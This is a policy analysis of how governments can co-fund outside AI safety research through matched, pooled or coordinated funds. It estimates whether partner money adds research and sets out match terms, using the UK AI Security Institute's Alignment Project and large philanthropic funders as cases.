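# Government co-funding of external AI safety research: matching, pooled funds and their risks

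## What co-funding is and who pays for AI safety research

Co-funding is any arrangement in which a government and at least one outside funder pay for the same research programme. In AI safety, the outside funder may be a foundation, a company or another government. The money goes to external research, done by universities, non-profits, companies or individuals outside the government body that funds it. Most of the direct experience of co-funding comes from the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) launched in July 2025, and the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

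### The research, and why governments pay outsiders to do it

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Alignment research is the part that studies how to make systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects and under human control. This is difficult because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* by the AI Security Institute (AISI). In model evaluation, researchers give a model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and record what it can do and how it behaves. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that AISI tests the most powerful models this way before their release.

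Governments do some AI safety research themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has recruited more than 100 technical staff. One reason to fund outside research as well is that a company that finds a better way to check a model bears the whole cost up front, while its competitors can use the result for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these fixed costs and spillovers probably leave exploratory safety research undersupplied, so public grants remain essential. The paper presents this as a strong suspicion and does not estimate the shortfall.

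Many of the useful skills are also found outside government. One Alignment Project grant went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and such people seldom work for a ministry. Governments have taken up some outside work. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), paid for Cybench, a Stanford test of models' hacking ability that evaluators now run before a model's release. It also paid for early work at the non-profit Redwood Research on AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even when a model tries to get round them. AISI now works on AI control too. Both examples come from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to donors, so they are selected successes and don't show how much such grants usually produce.

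Independence matters most for evaluation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, should be publicly funded and legally protected from the interests of the companies being tested. That argument is hard to reconcile with taking money from those same companies.

A government can pay alone. AISI did so with its Challenge Fund, which Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described at launch as a £5 million programme of grants of up to £200,000 each. Co-funding appeals to finance ministries because the same public budget seems to pay for more research. DSIT (2025) estimated that each pound of public research spending draws in £2 of private research spending on average in the long run. The R&D Missions Accelerator aims to attract £1.5 billion of private money with £500 million of public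 money, according to a letter published by the UK Parliament. Neither figure is about AI safety, as DSIT's is an average across all fields and the Accelerator's is a target for a different programme.

### Matched, pooled and coordinated funds

In matched funding, a stated rule ties one party's payment to what another party pays. The match ratio is the amount of public money released for each unit of outside money. If a ministry offers up to £10 million at 1:1 and outside funders contribute £6 million, the ministry releases £6 million, researchers receive £12 million, and the ministry keeps the remaining £4 million.

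Something like a match can also arise without a government rule. Coefficient Giving noted in the same appeal that many grantees want only a minority of their income from a single source, so a dollar from someone else lets them accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants. A public grant could presumably have the same effect.

A pooled fund puts several funders' money into one account and spends it under one set of rules. Candid's *Types of Funder Collaboratives* defines a pool as a fund whose managers spend the money without distinguishing the original donor. Suppose a ministry pays in £10 million, a foundation £6 million and a company £4 million. On paper, half of a £500,000 grant from the pool comes from the ministry, but nobody can trace any funder's money to a particular project. Funders usually hand over decisions as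 well as money. Alliance magazine's *Five questions to consider before plunging into a pooled fund* defines a pool as a separate entity to which the funders delegate authority. According to Candid's *Types of Advocacy Collaboratives*, some pools give each funder one vote and others weight votes by contribution. The ministry in the example would have a third of the votes under the first rule and half under the second.

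In a coordinated fund, the funders share the call for proposals and the review, but each keeps its own money. The same three funders might convene one panel, which recommends a £1 million project. The ministry signs a grant for £600,000, the foundation signs another for £400,000, and the company declines to take part. Bridgespan, a consultancy to non-profits, says the defining feature of coordinated funding is that each partner keeps its own grant-making rights. The drawback is that a project reviewers rank highly can still go unfunded if it fits no individual funder's preferences.

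Matching determines how much each party pays, while pooling and coordination determine who controls the money afterwards. A government can therefore match contributions to a pool, or match them project by project in a coordinated fund. The table covers the simple case of matching without a pool.

| | Matched fund | Pooled fund | Coordinated fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the money | Each funder, until the rule triggers its payment | One funder or an intermediary, in a single account | Each funder, throughout |
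| Who chooses projects | The party that the match agreement names | A joint board or the fund's staff | Each funder, from a shared ranking |
| Who signs the grant | Each funder for its own payment, unless the agreement sends both through one body | The fund or its host | Each funder, for its own share |
| Who answers to the legislature | The ministry, for its payment and for applying the rule | The ministry, for what it paid in, even where it lacks a majority of votes | The ministry, for the grants it signed |

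### What the outside funders want and what they bring

**Foundations.** Coefficient Giving wrote its 2025 appeal for wealthy donors, but much of the reasoning also applies to ministries. Coefficient Giving wants other funders to support good projects that Good Ventures will not, make grantees less dependent on one source, and correct its blind spots. It prefers advising donors on their independent giving to creating centralised pools, which suggests that a coordinated fund would suit it better than a pooled one.

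Foundations bring speed as well as money. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grantmaking reported approving $10 million for a new mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. Few ministries could approve grants this way, and few legislatures would want them to. According to the same post, staff time is the main limit on the organisation's growth. A government with reviewers and already assessed proposals therefore has something to offer even a foundation that spends far more on AI safety than the government does.

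**Companies.** Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, give similar reasons. When OpenAI granted $7.5 million to the Alignment Project in February 2026, it cited AISI's working grant process and its large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* adds that outside teams can pursue ideas that fit no company's roadmap, and states that the money does not influence which projects are selected. Beyond these public reasons, a company facing regulation gains from appearing beside a minister as a partner in safety, and is probably aware of this.

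Companies can contribute computing and model access as well as cash. A foundation can buy cloud time, but only the developer can give access to an unreleased model. These in-kind contributions can have a large nominal value. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million of public money for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, alongside up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

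**Other governments.** Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes back the Alignment Project, but their motives are less well documented. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes researchers from the UK and its partners shaping the direction of the field. A smaller state plausibly gets a say in a programme it could not staff alone. In return, it contributes public money and contacts among its own researchers.

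Two other backers on the list, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), are British public bodies. Like AISI, they are funded from DSIT's research budget, so any money they contribute also comes from British taxpayers.

Some foundations and their donors also hold stakes in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, holds a 26 percent stake in it, worth around $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures, had an Anthropic stake estimated at $500 million in November 2025. They had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest, as Forbes India's *Change agents* reported.

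### How much money there is

Funding totals for AI safety depend heavily on what they count. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million of commitments in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and recruiting people for the field). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* gives about $12 million for the same funder and year, because it counted only technical alignment and oversight projects. The figure of over $1 billion in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) covers all its causes in 2025, including global health, so it is not a total for AI safety.

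| Payer and recipient | Amount | Date or period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, to its grantees | $351m | 2025 | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| The same | Over $1bn | 2026, expected | The same; $352m of it in August alone | Coefficient Giving |
| UK government, to AISI | £66m | 2025/26 | Planned budget of the whole institute | DSIT |
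| The same | £60m a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30, as planned in October 2025 | The same, to maintain current operations | DSIT |
| The same | £120m extra | Announced 24 October 2026 | Testing, research and technical standards | HM Treasury |
| All backers, to the Alignment Project | £27m | Total at February 2026 | Support for alignment research | AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI, to the Alignment Project | $7.5m (about £5.6m) | February 2026 | A grant, within the £27m | OpenAI |
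| OpenAI and Anthropic, to the AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £200m | October 2026 | Model credits; none of it for AISI | HM Treasury |
| OpenAI Foundation, to its grantees | At least $1bn | 2026, pledged | All causes, including health and jobs | Observer |

The Chancellor confirmed the extra £120 million in the Budget (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). In its announcement, the Treasury did not specify the period the money covers or the share for outside researchers. Spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the £120 million would add £40 million a year, an increase of two thirds on the earlier plan.

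Even so, the public side is the smaller one. At the exchange rate OpenAI used in February 2026, Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 come to roughly £750 million, about twelve times AISI's originally planned budget for 2026/27, which also has to cover AISI's own laboratories. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, close to £120 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. That one grant is about as much as the Treasury added to AISI's entire funding. The size of a public match is therefore unlikely to attract Coefficient Giving, and officials would do better to offer reviewed proposals and perhaps access to government expertise.

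Pledges are a less certain guide to spending than budgets. The OpenAI Foundation's larger pledge, of $25 billion, has no time frame, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) noted, and the organisation paid out $7.6 million in 2024. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an informal tally on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a rough guess of $250 million for the foundation's AI safety giving in 2026. It also projects that Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, will move $350 million that year, up from $60 million in 2025. Its compiler calls many of the numbers best guesses and warns of some double counting.

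How long the philanthropic boom lasts depends partly on share prices. In September, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, says Anthropic has since listed, and asks how exposed safety funders would be if the developers lost 80 percent of their value. A ministry should ask the same question about its philanthropic partners before signing a five-year match.

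### Three risks

Opaque accounts are the most visible risk of co-funding. When AISI announced the £27 million total for the Alignment Project, it named fifteen partners but gave the contribution of only one, OpenAI. Readers cannot tell how much of the total was new outside money and how much came from other British public bodies.

Co-funding can make it unclear who is responsible for a decision, even when the accounts are clear. OpenAI paid for part of the Alignment Project, a non-profit called Renaissance Philanthropy helped to administer the grant, and AISI ran the selection. If a project misuses its funds, or if a company's critics go unfunded, a member of Parliament needs to know which of the three made the decision. Parliament will put that question to DSIT's ministers whether or not their officials had the power to decide.

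The remaining risk is wasted effort. Joint funds take time to negotiate and run, and Candid warns that belonging to a pool can take a great deal of a grantmaker's time, which Coefficient Giving says it lacks. The money can also add less research than the announced total suggests. Suppose a foundation would have spent £10 million on a topic alone, but cuts this to £6 million once a ministry agrees to match it at 1:1. The announced total is £12 million, but the ministry's £6 million has added only £2 million of research.

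## Deciding whether outside money will add research

An official who is offered co-funding should first estimate its additionality, meaning the research that would not happen without the arrangement.

### A test in four terms

The estimate starts with the outside contribution and makes three deductions:

Net addition = C − B − W − K

C is the outside funder's contribution, and B is what that funder would have spent on the same work anyway. W is the public money withdrawn because the outside funder contributed, and K is the extra cost of running the arrangement jointly.

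Suppose a foundation contributes £5 million, of which it would have spent £3 million on AI safety research anyway. The treasury cuts its own funding by £1 million in response, and joint administration costs £0.5 million. The arrangement then adds £0.5 million to research, a tenth of the foundation's contribution. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time.

| Case (all figures in £m) | C | B | W | K | Net addition |
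|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Foundation is new to the field | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Foundation would have spent it all anyway | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Treasury keeps its line whole | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Treasury trims its line by £3m | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Joint administration costs twice as much | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A pound counts the same in every term, so the terms that can vary most matter most. Here that is B, which can change the result by £5 million. If the other deductions stay the same, the arrangement adds nothing if the foundation would have spent at least £3.5 million, or 70 percent of its contribution, anyway. Running costs matter more in small deals because lawyers and committees cost much the same whatever the sum. If the foundation brought £3 million and would have spent 60 percent of it anyway, its £1.2 million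 of new money would not cover the other two deductions.

W can also be negative. If a finance ministry releases an extra £2 million only because a partner has come forward, the starting case adds £3.5 million instead of £0.5 million. B can exceed C if a foundation uses the joint fund as a reason to spend less on the topic overall.

B depends heavily on how broadly the official defines "the same work". Suppose the foundation would otherwise have given its £3 million to a different AI safety laboratory. B is then zero if the official counts only the fund's own projects, and £3 million if the official counts the whole field. A ministry that wants more AI safety research in total needs to count the whole field.

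Even the wider count leaves out where a donor's new money comes from. The couple behind Good Ventures have said they want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can, and the largest share so far has gone to global health, according to Forbes India. If such donors give more to AI safety, the money probably comes out of another cause or a later year, and a government that also pays for malaria control has some reason to care which.

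### What happens to private giving when public money arrives

Crowding out occurs when one funder gives less because another gives more, and crowding in occurs when it gives more for the same reason. Economists have mostly studied these effects among charities, by examining how private donations change after a government grant. Their findings help predict whether C is likely to exceed B.

Simple comparisons of grants and donations mislead because the same event can raise both. After a hurricane, the government and private donors both give more to the same shelters, even if each grant discourages some gifts. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, addressed this by isolating changes in grants that followed from the seniority of a state's members of Congress, which has little to do with a charity's appeal to donors. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American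 social-service charities from 1985 to 2002. In a plain regression, donations rose by a statistically insignificant 2.5 cents for each extra grant dollar. With the correction, they fell by about 76 cents per grant dollar.

That figure is imprecise, with a standard error of about 30 cents and a 95 percent range of roughly $0.18 to $1.34. It rose to $1.26 when Andreoni and Payne added environmental charities to the sample. Their finding about why donations fell is more useful. Donors hardly reacted to the grants, but the charities cut their fundraising by 14 cents per dollar of grant. Each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in about $5.60, so the cut accounts for the whole fall in donations.

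Canadian tax returns, unlike American ones, separate individual donors from foundations. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Crowding Oot*, used them to study more than 13,000 social-welfare and community charities. Total crowding out was between 83 and 98 percent, again mostly through reduced fundraising. With fundraising held constant, individuals gave more after a government grant, while foundations and other charities gave less and accounted for about a third of the crowding out. Andreoni and Payne suggest that individuals know little about a charity and read the grant as a mark of quality, whereas foundations already know the charity well and mainly notice that their own money now makes less difference. The split between donors is less certain than the total because the filings do not show which donors each dollar of fundraising targeted, so Andreoni and Payne had to assume that charities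 divide their fundraising budgets efficiently.

A British study, *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014), found much less displacement. It followed 5,071 applications to a National Lottery fund and compared the incomes of winners and rejected applicants before and after the decision. Winners' total income rose by just over 20 percent relative to that of rejected applicants, and the result held among borderline applications. For charities with incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, each pound of grant had added about £1 to total income by the fourth year after the award, so the grant displaced no other income. The study detected no gain for charities with incomes above £1 million, but the grants were small relative to their budgets, so it could have missed a real one. The British result may differ from the North American ones because most of the applications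 proposed new activities, which have few existing donors to lose.

Literature reviews do not settle whether government funding crowds out private giving. In *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a meta-analysis of earlier estimates, an extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less giving in experiments and 6 cents more in other data. The 6-cent average probably includes studies that did not correct for the hurricane problem. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concludes that little evidence of crowding out exists. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking compared four theoretical explanations in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, and none accounted for the spread of results. Officials should not use a percentage from these studies in the formula.

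There is less evidence on research money, and on balance it suggests crowding in. Andreoni and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Payne, in which larger government grants to a university increased private donations to it, and a 1997 study by Connolly, in which universities' external and internal research funding rose together. Connolly's result is a correlation, which may arise because strong departments attract both kinds of money. DSIT's estimate that each public pound draws in £2 of private research spending also suggests crowding in. However, much of that private spending presumably comes from companies that expect to sell something, and alignment research offers few products.

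The nearest evidence on how a treasury will respond to outside money comes from American states that earmarked lottery revenue for education. Andreoni and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Jones, which found that these lotteries raised significant revenue without significantly increasing education spending. Legislatures probably moved other money elsewhere. A ministry should therefore get its treasury to put the existing budget line in writing before the ministry announces a partner.

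### A field with a few very large donors

Large AI safety donors have professional staff and know their grantees, so the Canadian result for foundations is the closest guide to how they will behave. It suggests that they will respond to a public grant by putting their own money elsewhere. The larger American effect applies poorly to AI safety because it came from reduced fundraising. A food bank loses gifts when it stops sending appeals, but AI safety donors often invite requests themselves. Coefficient Giving, for example, says its grantmakers encourage grantees to bring them bigger plans.

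The charity studies also track each charity's income separately. If a foundation stops funding a shelter that has won a public grant and gives the money to another shelter, the first shelter's accounts show crowding out even though homeless people have lost nothing. A large AI safety donor is likely to move its money in the same way, since it has a budget for the whole field and many other projects to fund. Public grants therefore probably cost the field less private money than the charity figures imply. But that donor's contribution to a joint fund probably comes out of the same budget, in which case B is close to C.

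There are so few donors that an official can question each one instead of relying on an average. The official can ask what the foundation spent on the topic in the last three years, what its board has approved for the next three, and which of the government's highly ranked proposals its staff have already assessed. Coefficient Giving is short of staff and expects to keep refusing many good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. It would presumably fund its favourites without a ministry's help, and it has no reason to pay for projects it has already turned down. Its money would add research mainly by paying for good projects that its staff had never had time to find.

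A donor with no AI safety programme of its own is a better prospect, because its B is near zero and it would find it hard to choose good projects without someone else's reviewers.

The Alignment Project received more applications than it could fund. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026), a news item from a company that sells grant-writing tools, reported over 800 applications for the first 60 grants. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that OpenAI presented its money as a way to fund more projects that had already passed review. This is a reasonable sign that the money reached projects AISI would otherwise have turned down.

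OpenAI has not published what it would have spent on outside alignment research without the Alignment Project. The nearest clue is the OpenAI Foundation's 2024 giving, which Observer reported included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. If OpenAI would otherwise have given about $2 million a year, some $5.5 million of its grant was new. This is only a rough estimate because the company and the foundation give separately.

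### Benefits that do not depend on the sum

Co-funding can be worthwhile even when it adds little money, most concretely because funders can share the work of review. Reviewing 800 applications takes 4,800 hours if two reviewers each spend three hours on every application. A second funder running its own competition would need about as many hours again from the same small group of experts, who could otherwise be doing research. If the partner would otherwise have run a separate competition, this saving reduces K in the formula and may even make it negative.

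A government can also offer access and standing that foundations lack. Alignment Project grantees may receive computing resources and expert guidance as well as money, as Business Today reported, and AISI's staff test frontier models before release. A university may find it easier to accept a ministry's grant than one from a donor with shares in the companies under study. But a ministry paying alone could provide most of these advantages, so they justify co-funding only where the partner's money would otherwise have reached researchers without them.

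The last benefit is a signal to researchers. Someone who works on cryptography or game theory knows little about AI safety funding and may doubt that it will last. Several backers behind one programme may reassure them, provided the backers stay. A government grant seems to reassure individual donors in Canada in much the same way, but the analogy is weak because changing research field is a bigger decision than donating to a local charity.

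### Slower grants and fewer independent judges

Every funder with a right to approve a grant can also delay it, and the formula omits the loss from delay. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to research organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Suppose research loses a tenth of its value for each year it arrives late. Six months of negotiation over a £10 million public programme would then reduce the value of its research by about £0.5 million, enough to cancel everything the outside money adds in the starting case.

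The more serious objection is that pooling money reduces the variety of judgements about what to fund. Nobody yet knows which approaches to alignment will work, so a good proposal may look odd to most reviewers. Suppose three funders judge separately, and each has a 30 percent chance of recognising such a proposal. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If the three merge their money and appoint one panel with the same judgement, the chance falls to 30 percent.

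The calculation assumes that the funders' mistakes are independent. If all three consult the same experts and agree on what matters, three separate decisions are hardly better than one. Separate funders also make more bad grants. If each has a 10 percent chance of backing a worthless project, the chance that at least one does so is about 27 percent. Applicants must also write three proposals. In a young field these drawbacks are probably acceptable, because a failed small grant loses a known sum, while an idea that nobody funds may not be proposed again. The case for a single panel would be stronger in a mature field with agreed standards.

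AI safety has few funders, so losing one would matter. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI lists Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among its principal supporters. Schmidt Sciences also backs the Alignment Project, according to UK AISI. FAR.AI's funding shows that an organisation can get support from several funders without the government bringing them together.

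The funders' exposure to AI share prices makes the problem worse, because a fall could hurt several of them at once. A public budget line is safer, unless the government sets it to match what those donors give.

### One grant larger than the whole Alignment Project

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* confirms the amount and gives the terms. Resolution, formerly called Sequent, is a non-profit that wants to automate much of the work of alignment theory. Coefficient Giving committed $108 million outright and another $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the second week of July.

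The grant is worth more than four times the £27 million that all the Alignment Project's backers had raised by February 2026. The unconditional part alone, about £81 million, is three times that sum.

The speed differs as much as the scale. Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation, while AISI announced its first Alignment Project awards about seven months after the launch. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Coefficient Giving was assessing one applicant while AISI was running an open competition, which takes more time but provides the openness that is part of what the public pays for.

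AISI would gain little from asking Coefficient Giving to join its fund. A contribution of £5 million would be less than 1 percent of what the foundation expects to commit to AI safety this year. Unless the money went to proposals the foundation's staff would never have reached, nearly all of it would have gone to AI safety anyway, and the government would have spent time and lost independence for almost no extra research.

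The argument for variety is much stronger here. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start, and it considers helping to create missing organisations part of its job, so its judgement greatly influences which large AI safety organisations exist. Public money cannot match that influence, but it can pay for work that Coefficient Giving would not choose. At the Alignment Project's usual £50,000 to £1 million per project, even a modest budget can fund dozens of separate projects.

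However, funders with separate accounts may still judge proposals in the same way. Resolution's launch post lists researchers from AISI's Alignment Team among its people. Resolution's grant also includes a small budget for funding outside alignment research. Some of the people who shaped the government's view of good alignment research may therefore now help shape a private funder's view. An official who wants variety should check who reviews the proposals as well as who pays.

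The Resolution grant also shows why extra money may not buy an equal amount of extra research. Resolution says it pays well above non-profit and academic norms, and Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. When researchers are scarce, some new money just raises salaries or moves people between employers. The Alignment Project rejected many applicants, which suggests that the shortage is less severe among academics in neighbouring fields, although some of those proposals were presumably weak. A joint fund is therefore likely to add the most research when it pays people who do not yet work on AI safety.

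With a donor as large as Coefficient Giving, AISI may do best to share reviews but keep the money separate. AISI could pass on its assessments of good proposals it cannot afford, with the applicants' consent, and the foundation could fund whichever it liked at its own pace. This would keep much of the benefit of shared review, and AISI would still decide for itself how to spend its public budget.

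## Setting the terms of a match

A match is worth offering if partners give more because public money depends on their contributions. The official has to set the ratio, cap and deadline, and decide who commits first, whether the match covers the whole programme or each project, which contributions count, and what happens to unmatched public money. The match has to do better than the government would by spending its budget without conditions.

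### The break-even point

Suppose a government offers £20 million in 1:1 matching funds and partners contribute £12 million. The government releases £12 million, researchers receive £24 million, and the remaining £8 million lapses and returns to the treasury. If the government had spent the £20 million unconditionally, partners might have added only £6 million, but researchers would have received £26 million. In that case, the match doubles the partners' contribution but leaves researchers with £2 million less.

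Call the public budget G, the match ratio r, the outside money that the match attracts P, and the outside money that would have come without a match U. Until the public budget runs out, the match produces P + rP, while unconditional spending produces G + U. The match therefore pays for more research only if:

P > (G + U) / (1 + r)

In the example this is (20 + 6) / (1 + 1), or £13 million, so partners have to give more than twice what they would have given anyway. Once the public budget runs out, the government spends the same amount either way, and the match only has to attract more than U.

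| Outside money under the match (£m) | Public money released (£m) | Total (£m) | Difference from unconditional spending (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 12 | −14 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | −2 |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 16 | 16 | 32 | +6 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | +14 |
| 25 | 20 | 45 | +19 |

The calculation gives no value to the money that lapses. That is right for a research ministry that loses it permanently, but a finance ministry can spend it on something else. If each returned pound does half as much good elsewhere as it would in AI safety research, the break-even point falls to about £10.7 million. If it does just as much good, the match only has to bring in more than £6 million. The two ministries can therefore reasonably disagree about the same match.

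The calculation also treats all the outside money as new to the field. If half of it would have gone to AI safety research anyway, the break-even point rises to about £15.3 million. If none of it is new, the match can't do better than unconditional spending, and equals it only if partners bring the full £20 million.

### Ratio and cap

A more generous ratio lowers the break-even point. At 2:1, partners need to contribute about £8.7 million to break even, and £10 million releases the whole budget. At 1:2, where each outside pound releases only 50p, they need to contribute about £17.3 million. The break-even point moves because the ratio changes how much of its own money the government holds back, so it would move even if no partner reacted to the ratio.

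*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) tested whether matching offers increase giving, using fundraising letters to 50,083 past donors to an American political non-profit. A third received an ordinary appeal, and the rest received the same appeal with an offer to match their gifts at 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1. Offering a match increased the share of recipients who gave by 22 percent, from about 1.8 to 2.2 percent, and the money raised per letter by 19 percent. The higher ratios raised no more than 1:1 did.

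A 19 percent increase would help a charity, but it would be far too small for the government in the example. It would raise the partners' £6 million to about £7.1 million, and the match needs £13 million. The experiment gives a government no reason to open with an offer above 1:1, unless it mainly wants to make sure its own money gets spent.

Karlan and List also varied the stated maximum that the matching donor would pay, from $25,000 to $100,000, and found no clear effect on giving. A cap still matters to a government because it limits what the treasury can be asked to pay and, in a field with a few very large donors, affects whose money gets matched. Coefficient Giving could claim the whole £20 million with less than 3 percent of what it expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. That would leave no matching money for donors new to the field, whose contributions are more likely to be additional.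 A limit of £4 million per funder would leave room for at least five funders.

### The deadline and the first commitment

Public budgets usually expire at the end of a financial year, so the deadline for partners to commit money has to fall well before then. In Britain, where the financial year ends on 31 March, a September deadline would give officials six months to sign grants and find another use for unmatched money. A very short deadline favours funders that decide quickly, such as Coefficient Giving, and money that partners already planned to give. A company that sets its budget once a year, or a foundation whose board meets quarterly, may need most of a year to find new money.

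The government also has to decide whether to commit its money first or wait for its partners. *Matched fundraising* (Huck and Rasul, 2011) compared the two approaches in an experiment with the Bavarian State Opera in Munich, which wrote to 14,000 regular attendees to raise money for a charitable project. Some letters mentioned no other donor, some announced that an anonymous donor had already given €60,000, and the rest said that this donor would match each gift, either in full or at 50 cents per euro.

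Donors who received an ordinary letter gave about €74 on average. The average was about €132 when the letter announced the €60,000 as a lead gift, which is a large donation made before the appeal begins and without conditions, about €101 with the 50-cent match, and about €92 with the full match. Slightly more people responded to the matches, but the full match still brought in only about €3.90 per letter, compared with €4.60 for the lead gift, before counting the large donor's own money. Huck and Rasul concluded that a charity free to use a large gift as it likes raises the most by simply announcing it.

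The two experiments are consistent, because Karlan and List compared a match with a letter that mentioned no large donor. Some of the increase they found may have come from telling people that someone else was giving, which a lead gift also does without making that money conditional on other donations. *Matching and challenge gifts to charity* (Rondeau and List, 2008) supports this explanation. In this smaller experiment with supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada, announcing a gift that had already been made increased donations, but offering a match did not.

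A government can make the equivalent of a lead gift by announcing a fixed budget and inviting others to add to it. This removes any threat that the money will lapse, but partners can see that the programme will go ahead whether or not they contribute. If no partner wants to commit first, the government can ask each to sign a commitment that takes effect only when outside commitments reach, say, £10 million. That protects each partner from being the only one to pay, and the government's own grants can start in the meantime.

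### Foundations and companies are not small donors

These experiments are only a rough guide to how large funders behave. The averages come from thousands of households, most of which ignored the letter. An official may have only ten possible partners, and a single refusal can decide whether the match breaks even. Unlike a household, a foundation can also negotiate, for example by offering £8 million on condition that the ministry pays 2:1. The foundation may guess that ministers who have announced a £20 million programme will not want to explain why £8 million went unspent.

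A large funder could also respond more strongly to a match than a household would. A foundation has staff who can check whether the public money depends on its decision, and if it does, a 1:1 match doubles the effect of every pound the foundation gives. But the foundation may move the money from another AI safety grant, and the experiments could not have detected this because they recorded gifts to only one organisation.

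Companies have different reasons to contribute. A frontier developer that gets most of the publicity from its first £500,000 has little reason to give £5 million, whatever the match ratio. Requiring a minimum contribution to be named as a partner would probably raise more from companies than offering a better match.

No published experiment has randomised match offers among large research funders, and there are probably too few such funders for anyone to run one. Before announcing any terms, officials can ask each funder how much it would give with and without a match, though funders have an incentive to exaggerate the difference.

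### Matching the programme or each project

In a programme-level match, partners contribute to the whole fund and reviewers choose among all the proposals. In a project-level match, each applicant has to find a partner for its own proposal. Project-level matching saves the ministry the work of finding partners and shows that someone outside government values each project, but it excludes applicants that cannot find a partner.

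A rule that requires a commercial partner for each project would tend to screen out the work that needs public money. For example, suppose two teams each ask for £400,000 and a partner must pay half. One team wants to test the software in self-driving cars, and a car maker agrees to pay because it can use the results. The other wants to prove mathematical limits on how well humans can supervise a more capable AI system. Reviewers prefer the second proposal, but it finds no partner because no company can sell such a proof, so the first team gets the grant. This bias towards applied work is a serious problem in AI safety, where companies already have too little reason to pay for exploratory research. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which came out of a one-day meeting of American researchers, makes a similar case for public funding.

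Teams at rich universities also have an advantage, because their institutions have offices that look for partners and reserves that can cover a funding shortfall. For years, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) required or accepted cost sharing, in which the applicant's university or its partners pay part of a project's cost. In 2004 its governing body, the National Science Board, abolished nearly all such requirements. The Board later reviewed the results in *Investing in the Future* (2009).

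The Board concluded that cost sharing could put institutions with less money at a disadvantage, and it recommended that NSF forbid applicants to volunteer contributions. Such offers had never been an official criterion, but applicants believed they helped. The Board also decided that abolition had gone too far, and it supported mandatory contributions in a few programmes whose purpose is partnership, including the Engineering Research Centers, where universities work with companies. The review relied largely on consultation, so it does not show how many good proposals NSF lost to cost sharing. It does support distinguishing programmes meant to serve the partners who pay from those meant to find the best research.

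NSF's Major Research Instrumentation programme, which funds scientific equipment, required universities that award doctorates to pay 30 percent of the cost but exempted smaller colleges. In 2022 Congress suspended the requirement for five years. A government that requires project-level matching in AI safety could similarly exempt poorer institutions, as well as theoretical work.

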